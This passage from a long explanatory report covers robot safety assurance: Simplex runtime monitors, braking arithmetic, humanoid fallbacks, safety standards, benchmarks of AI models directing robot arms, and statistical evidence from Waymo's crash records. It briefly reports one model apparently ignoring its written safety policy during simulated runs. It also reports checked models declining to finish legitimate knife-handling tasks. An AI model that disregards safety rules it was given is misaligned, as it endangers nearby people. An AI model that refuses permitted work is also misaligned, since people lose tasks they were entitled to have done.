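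Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the rescue to introduce runtime assurance, which means checking a machine's commands while it operates and overriding the unsafe ones. The commands may come from a person, as in the F-16, or from software. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) appeared. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, Simplex pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor decides which of them is in charge:

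1. The capable controller, which might be a neural network, proposes the next movement.
2. The monitor predicts where that movement would leave the robot.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the robot safe from there.
4. If so, the movement goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over at once.

The third step matters because a robot that is obeying every rule may already be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to act while the car can still stop. A related kind of filter changes the proposed command as little as possible instead of switching to a backup, so a robot might continue on its way by swinging slightly wider around a bed.

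This design is attractive mainly because its safety proof doesn't depend on the capable controller. A company can replace its AI model without verifying the monitor and backup again, and a more complex model doesn't make the proof harder. A bad update could still make every robot in a fleet useless, but the monitor should still prevent unsafe behavior. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats such safeguards as a practical complement to testing, since realistic learned systems can't yet be completely verified.

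Even the backup may be hard to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that checks during operation can replace this advance verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

All these proofs are about a mathematical model of the machine, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones. The monitor also needs accurate data on where things are. Uber's software in Tempe kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions, and a monitor that relied on the same tracking would probably have missed the danger too. *Synergistic Simplex* favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors, because identical copies can share a fault. The Volvo's factory-fitted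 automatic braking was a separate system of this kind, but Uber had switched it off.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

For a robot on wheels, the backup can often be a brake. The monitor then needs to know the stopping distance, which has two parts:

stopping distance = speed × reaction delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a hospital robot needs 0.2 seconds to detect an obstacle and start braking, and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. Harder braking might tip it over or spill what it carries.

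| Speed (metres per second) | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 m | 0.13 m | 0.23 m |
| 1.0 | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.70 m |
| 1.5 | 0.30 m | 1.13 m | 1.43 m |
| 2.0 | 0.40 m | 2.00 m | 2.40 m |

Suppose the robot drives towards a parked bed at 1.5 metres per second and the monitor checks ten times a second, so the robot covers 15 centimetres between checks. When the bed is 1.60 metres away, the gap at the next check will be 1.45 metres, which is just enough to stop, so the capable controller keeps driving. At 1.45 metres, waiting for another check would leave only 1.30 metres, which is too little. The backup brakes immediately, and the robot stops about 2 centimetres from the bed. A real design would leave a wider margin.

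The automatic brake can also protect a patient who steps out a metre in front of the robot, whereas a remote supervisor would react too slowly. At 1 metre per second, the brake stops the robot in 0.70 metres, but at 1.5 metres per second the robot would still hit the patient at about 0.9 metres per second. If people can appear a metre away, the hospital has to cap the speed at roughly 1.2 metres per second. A limit on force is also useful in case the brake fails.

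These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a wet floor halves the braking, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 1.20 metres to stop and hits the patient. If the floor is dry but the patient is walking towards the robot at the same speed, the gap between them must be at least 1.90 metres, because the patient keeps walking during the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop. A monitor that always allows for this would make the robot move very slowly through a busy corridor, while one that assumes people will stand still would speed up deliveries but eventually let the robot hit someone. The hospital and the manufacturer have to decide how much risk to accept, because a formula can't settle this.

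### When stopping makes things worse

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use AI, concludes that no response is safe for every machine. Stopping, which the example treats as safe, can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. It can also harm people nowhere near the robot, as when a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance in San Francisco.

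A safe fallback therefore has to suit the machine. A robotaxi needs to leave the traffic lane, and a robot arm may need to lower its load before switching off. The F-16 could not stop in mid-air, so its backup was to climb.

Humanoids are the hardest case because they need power to stay upright, so a button that simply cuts the power makes them fall. A robot 1.7 metres tall can land on anyone within about 1.7 metres of its feet, including whoever has just pressed a button on its chest. A better fallback would be to crouch or sit down before switching off, but this requires working motors, balance sensors and software, which may be what has failed. The backup in a Simplex design is supposed to be simple enough to verify, but sitting down safely on two legs is far more complicated than braking on four wheels.

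The international standards reflect this difference. ISO 10218:2025 applies to industrial robots. According to Eide and Holt, it and related standards cover physical matters such as collision forces, emergency stops and the space a robot may occupy, but not whether a robot recognises a task it should decline. Their company proposes a certificate to fill that gap, so they have an interest in pointing it out.

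ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover robots that must actively balance and could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, and Eide and Holt still listed it as one in September. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a humanoid in a car factory could fall within its scope, but one in a living room would not. For homes, ISO points to ISO 13482. The current edition dates from 2014, and ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft revision for service robots, was still unpublished in April 2026.

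### Dangers that a distance sensor can't detect

A robot can keep its distance from everyone, stay under every force limit and still ruin a phone by lowering it into a bowl of water. Preventing this requires knowledge of what a phone is and what water does to it. Foundation models contain much of this knowledge, so developers can try giving them written safety rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes "constitutions" for robots, which are rules in ordinary language placed at the start of the model's instructions. The paper also introduces ASIMOV, a test of physical safety.

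*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. The researchers, nearly all at Google DeepMind, tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models available in September 2025. They used 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos, both based on injury reports from American hospitals. They also used 164 generated images, each with a rule about what the robot could handle. Under one rule, each arm could carry up to 10 kilograms, heavier objects needed both arms, and the robot could not lift anything over 20 kilograms. The model then had to point to the objects the robot could safely lift. If any point landed on a forbidden object, the answer counted as a violation.

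On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. On the images, every model had a violation rate of at least 30 percent, and the rates in the main comparison ranged from 38.6 to 75 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 had the most trouble with rules about the robot's gripper, while GPT-5 had equal trouble with rules about the gripper and rules about materials. The models usually identified dangers described in text but often failed to account for them when given a picture and a particular robot body.

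These percentages don't predict how often a robot would hurt someone at home. No robot moved during the test, and every image the researchers kept contained at least one forbidden object. The results improved when models had more time to reason. After training on only 200 similar examples, one of Google's own robotics models had the lowest violation rate.

Google released a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes it as a test of models that direct a robot's movements. Such a model should refuse tasks that break the robot's limits and trigger a protective stop if hardware fails or a person comes too close. It should also hold back movements that the robot probably can't manage, and ask a person when an instruction is unclear. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026)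 claims that Google's new model follows safety instructions and detects people nearby better than its predecessor and other leading models. The model also halted a humanoid when someone was close.

This is a company's account of its own product, and Google is more cautious in other documents. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for healthcare, transport or other work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Its web page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the models' ability to stop when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

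### What the newest models do with a real arm

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report results from outside Google in *LEASH*, using models from autumn 2026. They let each model direct a robot arm through up to 92 simulated tasks, three times each, and 13 tasks with a real arm. They counted a run as harmful if the arm caused harm or came close to it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. They then repeated the tasks with added safety checks.

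| Model | Harmful runs in simulation | With checks | Harmful runs with a real arm | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

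Without the checks, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The newest models therefore still make such mistakes. Comparing the percentages with those from ASIMOV-2.0 would not show whether models have improved, because the tasks and scoring differ.

The checks work a little like Simplex. A second AI model looks at the camera images and can reject the task, each proposed action, and any attempt to open the gripper or pour. Both models read the same written safety policy. Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy and the checks separately, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. The second model is also unverified, unlike the backup in Simplex. And there were only 13 runs. A robot that causes harm in one run out of ten would have about a one-in-four chance of completing 13 runs without causing any.

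Caution also limits what a robot can do. Two real tasks were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. The four models that caused no harm with the checks never completed either task safely. In some trials, the arm lifted and the model then declined to continue. Refusing to hand over a knife is sensible in many homes, but it is a serious limitation in a kitchen assistant.

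### Why written rules need a separate safeguard

A force limit in the motor works even when the model is wrong, whereas a rule in the model's instructions works only if the model applies it correctly. If the model mistakes a phone for a bar of soap, a rule about keeping electronics dry won't help. A model can also fail to follow the rules. In some of the simulated runs, Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the safety policy, which explains part of the harm it still caused.

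Speed is another reason. When Zhu and colleagues first tried the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer, each check took about 20 seconds, long enough for a robot moving at 1 metre per second to travel about 20 metres. They switched to faster models that only score a proposed action, and the checks then added less than 2 percent to the total time. But those models still judge images, and there is no proof that they will do so correctly.

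Some of the failures were also physical. GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop, and Grok hit a camera. Ordinary limits on force and working space are meant to prevent or soften such collisions, and they don't require the model to understand milk or electricity. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes combining safety reasoning by the model with lower-level systems for avoiding collisions.

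Engineers can sometimes have a simple device check for a danger that the robot would otherwise have to understand. With the care robot's locked insulin cabinet, for example, the robot only has to check the doctor's rules and doesn't have to understand diabetes. A load sensor can enforce the 20-kilogram rule even if the model misjudges the weight of a box. Other dangers are harder to reduce to a simple check. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a person who had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round, which no force limit would have prevented. Until a robot reliably remembers such things, its owner could limit its operating domain by keeping it away from food altogether.

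### What European law asks of the supervisor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, is due to apply from January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive based on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. For autonomous mobile machines, the new law adds the role of supervisor. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the farm-machinery association CEMA, the machine must send information and alerts to the supervisor, who can stop and restart it.

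The supervisor adds to the built-in limits but can't replace them, because an alert may come too late for a sudden hazard, and a silent failure triggers no alert. The remote stop also has to trigger a fallback that suits what the robot is doing. If a supervisor presses the stop while a humanoid is helping someone out of a chair, the robot should lower the person gently before it stops.

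## How much testing would justify more autonomy?

A humanoid that lowers a person gently in the laboratory may still drop somebody in a nursing home, and only testing can show how often. Testing moves roughly from simulation to a test track, then to supervised use in the field, and finally to unsupervised use. Each stage is closer to the robot's real work than the one before, but costs more and exposes more people to harm. How much testing is enough depends mostly on how rare the harm is. A few weeks of testing can show that a hospital robot seldom gets stuck, but 271 million driverless miles are still too few to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

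### From simulation to unsupervised use

A simulator can run the same corridor a million times overnight and include events too dangerous to stage. Waymo's Safety Impact web page describes reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which the company's software took the place of the human drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But because people had caused all of these crashes, replaying them can't reveal the crashes that only software would cause, such as the one in Tempe, where Uber's program kept discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, adds that roboticists often don't know why a result from simulation holds in the real world.

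A test track adds real brakes, real sensors and wet floors. Engineers can send a dummy into a robot's path two hundred times and measure the stopping distance they had only calculated. However, they choose the hazards, so a robot that passes may still fail on one they didn't think of.

Supervised field use exposes the robot to hazards that testers didn't choose. But the supervisor prevents some harm, so the results reflect the robot and the supervisor together. After each intervention, engineers also have to work out whether the robot would have hit something or the supervisor was just being careful. Only unsupervised use measures how often the robot hurts people when nobody is ready to intervene, and by then the public bears the risk. Even then, silent failures go uncounted unless somebody looks for them.

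Developers don't have to finish one kind of test before starting the next. In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger followed a small company through ten months of tests on a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps. The light can harm people, so a camera system has to switch the lamps off when someone is near. The engineers first tested this with the robot standing still, then added people half hidden by desks, a moving robot and, finally, whole disinfection jobs.

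They also ran two kinds of field test. In exploratory tests, two or three times a week, an engineer tried to break the robot and often fixed the fault on the spot. Once a feature was stable, they ran planned endurance tests full-time for a week. The exploratory tests found unusual failures that the company's risk analysis could have missed, but they couldn't give a failure rate, because the engineer picked hard cases and the software kept changing. An endurance test can give one if nobody changes the software during the test.

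### Why many robot trials are explorations

In a controlled experiment, researchers state what they expect, vary one factor while holding the others steady, and describe the method well enough for others to repeat it. In *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, Amigoni and Schiaffonati looked for such experiments in 11 award-winning papers from two major robotics conferences between 2010 and 2015. They found demonstrations that a robot could do a task, measurements of how well it did, and comparisons between designs, but experiments that fully met the standard were hard to find.

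They call much of the rest "explorative". No theory predicts what the robot will do in its surroundings, so the researchers put it there, watch, and improve it. Schiaffonati gives the example of a team of robots searching a building for victims after a gas leak. Nobody can say in advance whether a slow version of the team with long-range sensors would do better in that building than a faster version with shorter-range sensors.

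Exploring is a sensible way to develop a robot, but it provides weak evidence that the robot is ready to work alone. The people who run the tests usually built the robot, so they have an interest in the outcome. Amigoni and Schiaffonati also note that most of the 11 papers gave only hints of the rounds of trial and repair, and described only the final successful tests in detail. Readers therefore can't tell how many failures came before those successes.

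Before starting a trial meant to justify more autonomy, the company should set the software version, the place, the number of hours and the events that will count as failures. Someone other than the designers should count the failures. Schiaffonati recommends introducing robots gradually and monitoring the effects, but this leaves open what result should be good enough for the next step.

### What an accident-free trial proves

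Suppose a hospital robot works for 1,000 hours and injures nobody. Its true injury rate might be zero, or it might be one in 2,000 hours and the hospital was lucky. To find out how high the rate could plausibly be, assume that injuries happen independently of one another at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−rn). Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would have made the result less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate that survives is the one at which

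e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, after *n* hours without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the hourly rate is about 3/*n*. For the hospital robot, 1,000 hours without an injury gives a bound of about three injuries per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. At 22 hours a day, the trial lasts about 45 days and can't rule out an injury every 15 days.

If an event never happens during a trial, the trial rules out only rates above about three events in the same length of time. In one of the longer hospital trials, a medication robot ran in two patient care units for 125 days. If it injured nobody, the trial would rule out only rates above about one injury every 42 days.

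The rule also assumes that somebody notices every event. If nurses notice only half of the robot's errors, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. And it assumes that conditions stay the same. Ten robots running for 100 hours each also give 1,000 hours, but if they all worked in the same quiet ward, the result is weak evidence of how they would perform in a crowded one.

### Driving 275 million miles without a death

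Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. For the upper bound to fall to that rate, an automated fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet covers the distance in 69 weeks, so the test is no longer impractical for a company of that size.

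It is still a harsh test, since a car exactly as safe as a human driver would have three deaths in 275 million miles on average, and would pass only 5 percent of the time. A car twice as safe would pass only 22 percent of the time. A company whose cars are involved in a death can still show parity, meaning a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, but it needs more miles:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show parity |
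|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent takes far longer. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them, and would need other kinds of evidence.

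### Eighteen successes out of twenty

Running only a few trials also makes it hard to compare robots that handle objects. Many of these robots run on a learned policy, a program trained on examples to turn camera images into movements. If one policy puts a cup away in 18 of 20 trials and another does so in 15 of 20, the difference between 90 and 75 percent could be due to chance.

The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with the result, runs from 68 to 99 percent for the first policy and from 51 to 91 percent for the second. The intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't show that the difference is due to chance. In a direct test, if the two policies were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would still appear about 40 percent of the time, so the trial doesn't establish that one policy is better. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting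 a true difference between success rates of 90 and 75 percent, researchers would need about 100 trials of each policy.

The Toyota Research Institute ran a much larger comparison for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its researchers trained policies on almost 1,700 hours of robot data from many tasks and compared them with policies trained on only one. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The comparisons were blind and randomised, so the people running the real robots didn't know which policy was in control and couldn't favour one, even unintentionally. The policies with broader training generally succeeded more often, coped better with changed conditions and needed less data to learn a new task.

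Although 1,800 trials is a large number for this field, at 100 trials per policy they allow only nine comparisons between two policies on one task. The study also measured task success rather than safety. If a robot completed 1,800 trials without hurting anybody, its true rate could still be one injury in 600 trials. A home robot doing 50 chores a day would complete 600 in 12 days.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

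Waymo has by far the largest published record of any robot working near the public without a person at the controls. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police records where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for crashes with any injury, because a federal estimate suggests that 32 percent of them are not reported to police. Waymo's percentages imply the counts below. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates, treating the benchmark as known.

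| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

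Waymo did this analysis itself, which is an obvious concern. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, and anyone can download the data, but outside checks carry more weight. The most thorough is by researchers at IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, compares Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas. During those years, companies had to report even tiny bumps to the federal government, whereas people often don't report theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

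According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles met that standard, 68 percent below the human rate. The same Poisson method gives an interval of about 60 to 76 percent for that reduction. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied a lot by city. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the cars drove few miles. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be right, because they cover different years and many police-reported crashes injure nobody, but a single percentage for "safety" would hide the difference.

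Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report also takes judgement. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written version of the same test. The model classed 26.8 percent of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 percent for the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's driverless count were too low by the same proportion, the reduction would shrink from 68 to about 61 percent.

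### Objections to the comparison

Many Waymo cars are empty when they crash, so they have fewer people to injure. Jang found that the car was empty in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among more serious crashes, 28 percent of those involving automated cars caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only automated cars with people in them, the share causing an injury rose from 28 to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap.

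Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of its benefit. But it replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. This is a strong reply, because airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. A rough calculation also supports it. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion as the share in Jang's data, from 28 to 44 percent, there would be about 285 instead of 183, which is still 72 percent below the benchmark.

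The correction for unreported injuries is also uncertain, because a national estimate may not fit these cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

Another objection, as Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against an alert driver. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate alert drivers' crash rate without knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody does. It also argues that the average driver is the right comparison for judging its effect on today's roads. That comparison is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but less so for a careful driver deciding whether to take one.

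Drivers of newer cars are a somewhat tougher benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for drivers overall and 90 percent lower than for drivers of cars with modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

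Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with very low speed limits, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes cause fewer injuries. Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood partly corrects for this, but it can't adjust for the time of day because the available human mileage figures are annual averages. Choosing slower streets is a legitimate way to drive more safely, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform on faster roads.

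Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human drivers, though some people suspect that robotaxis cause such crashes by braking unexpectedly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Rear-end crashes make up such a large share mainly because Waymo's cars have so few crashes of other kinds. Still, the review concluded that when Waymo's cars did make mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, and the worst mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place.

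### Do the miles settle the question of deaths?

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among automated cars from 2021 to 2024, but that doesn't show the cars are as safe as human drivers. By the rule of three, Waymo's 50 million driverless miles without a death are compatible with up to 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers.

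According to City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, Waymo's cars have since been involved in two fatal crashes, and neither of the people killed was riding in the Waymo. In one of them, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled, according to *Data*, an article on Tucson.com.

If those two were the only deaths by June 2026, the rate would be 0.74 per 100 million miles. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.09 to 2.66, so Waymo's rate could be far below the human rate of 1.09 or more than double it. The comparison is rough, because 1.09 is a national figure that includes freeways. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. If the count stayed at two, Waymo would need about 578 million miles in total to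 show parity with human drivers, which would take roughly another year and a half at 4 million miles a week. A third death would raise that total to 711 million.

The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. But that inference would fail if the cars had a rare fault that usually killed people when it occurred.

A dispute in New York shows how easily people read too much into such small numbers. According to City Journal, which defends robotaxis, a report by the advocacy group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program claims that Waymo has significantly more crashes with deaths or serious injuries per mile than the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. The report counted three such crashes in 220 million Waymo miles and 16 in 1.75 billion miles for those other vehicles. At their rate, Waymo would have had about two.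 A fleet that averaged two would have three or more about a third of the time, so the difference could easily be luck, and the report acknowledged that the rates might be comparable.

For injuries of any severity, where there are many more crashes to count, Waymo's rate in the same report was 0.71 per million miles and the New York fleet's was 2.15. The New York fleet's serious-injury rate is about 0.009 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the cities where it operates is 0.21, or 23 times as high. Differences in driving can hardly explain all of that gap, so the two sources probably define a serious injury differently.

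### What weakens an old record

A safety record describes one version of a robot in one place. Waymo combines all its software releases in one total, as researchers commonly do with other safety technology, because splitting the miles would leave too few for a meaningful comparison. It says recent miles dominate the total. In the four cities other than Atlanta, about 92 million of the 263 million miles come from the first half of 2026.

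Pooling miles across software versions can still hide a bad release. Suppose Waymo changes its software every six weeks. Each version would then drive about 24 million miles, which is too few to show that its death rate is acceptably low. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 12.5 per 100 million miles. Injury crashes are more frequent, so they would reveal a problem much sooner. In 4 million miles, about a week's driving, Waymo's cars average about 3 injury crashes, compared with an expected 15 for human drivers. A release that drove no better than people would therefore probably stand out within a week or two. Waymo says it also checks each new version against acceptance criteria before releasing it.

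Moving to a new city raises the same problem. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo presenting Atlanta as evidence that its safety carries over. After 5.4 million miles there, injury crashes were 86 percent below the benchmark, a statistically significant result. By June, Waymo's page listed a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. But over the 8.6 million miles driven by then, human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes, and a system no safer than they are would have none about 15 percent of the time.

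Atlanta is also fairly similar to the other cities. Waymo says that none of the places in its comparison gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon run driverless cars in Denver, where it snows every winter. It also plans to operate in London and Singapore, where people drive on the left. Waymo was still testing its new Hyundai model with a specialist on board, which is sensible because brakes and sensor positions differ between vehicles.

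More miles add little evidence about how the cars handle events that affect a whole city at once. A blackout affects hundreds of cars in the same way on the same evening, so it doesn't provide hundreds of independent tests. The fleet has been through only a handful of such emergencies, however far it has driven.

The record also includes help from people. Waymo describes remote assistance as part of the system's design, and says an outside audit found that it follows good industry practice. It is fair to include this help in the crash figures, because passengers ride in the system as a whole, but the figures then apply only to cars with that amount of help. If Waymo gave each agent twice as many cars, or let the cars cross dark junctions without asking, the old miles would be weaker evidence because the system would be different.

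Finally, crash counts leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance during a blackout still adds crash-free miles to the total. Smart Cities Dive also mentions Waymos that drove into flooded streets and passed stopped school buses. Such events can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no Waymo crashes linked to freeway construction in Phoenix.

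The comparison also omits some collisions. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Understanding AI. It stopped in the right lane on a stretch with no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison would exclude this crash because it covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touched the Waymo.

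## How can autonomy be extended in stages and withdrawn?

Staged deployment means expanding in steps how much robots do on their own, where they operate or how many are in use, with evidence required at each step. It keeps people in control only if the robots stay within their current step and somebody can return them to an earlier one when things go wrong. The Waymo that stopped on US 101 did not meet the first condition, because the company had not qualified it to drive there.

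### A staged plan for one hospital robot

Suppose a hospital wants a delivery robot to carry medicines to every ward, day and night, with nobody following it. It might get there in six steps:

1. The hospital fixes the operating domain. At first the robot carries only linen, on one floor, on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m.
2. The manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for that use in that setting. A claim that the robot stops within 0.70 metres, for example, needs braking tests on the hospital's own floors.
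3. Before the trial starts, the hospital and the manufacturer agree which results will earn the robot more freedom and which will cost it some.
4. The robot works under supervision. Someone walks behind it and logs every intervention, along with any errors the robot didn't notice.
5. If the robot meets the target, the hospital widens one thing, such as the working hours, and starts counting again.
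6. The hospital keeps monitoring after the last promotion, because the software, the staff and the building will all change.

The third step matters because, by the time the robot fails, the hospital may have reassigned its porters and the manufacturer may have announced a launch, which would give both reasons to excuse the failure.

The fifth step, making changes separately, is slow. Six changes of 400 hours each would take about eight months at ten hours a day. But if the hospital added night shifts and a second building in the same week and interventions doubled, nobody could tell whether the dark corridors or the new lifts caused the increase. The hospital would also have to test the changes in combination, because two changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together. For example, a lift that works all day in the second building might be locked at night.

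### California's three permits

California has written a similar sequence into law. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026). A company starts with a permit to test with a driver in the seat. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires that driver to be able to take over immediately. After 50,000 test miles across the intended operating domain, the company can apply for a second permit, to test with the driver's seat empty. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 test miles without a driver before the company can apply for the third permit, for deployment. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but only for free.

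Until this year, California barred driverless trucks weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. Companies must now complete 500,000 miles with these trucks at each of two stages. They can drive most of those miles in other states, but at least 200,000 of the million total must be in California, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

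The mileage minimum for cars is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above one crash every 16,700 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about one every 265,000 miles, so a car that crashed nearly 16 times as often as a human driver could plausibly complete the minimum without an injury crash. The miles are more useful for counting common problems, such as hard braking and driverless cars getting stuck, which companies must also report. If a car got stuck 50 times in 50,000 miles, the 95 percent interval would run from about 37 to 66, which is narrow enough to compare with a later version's count.

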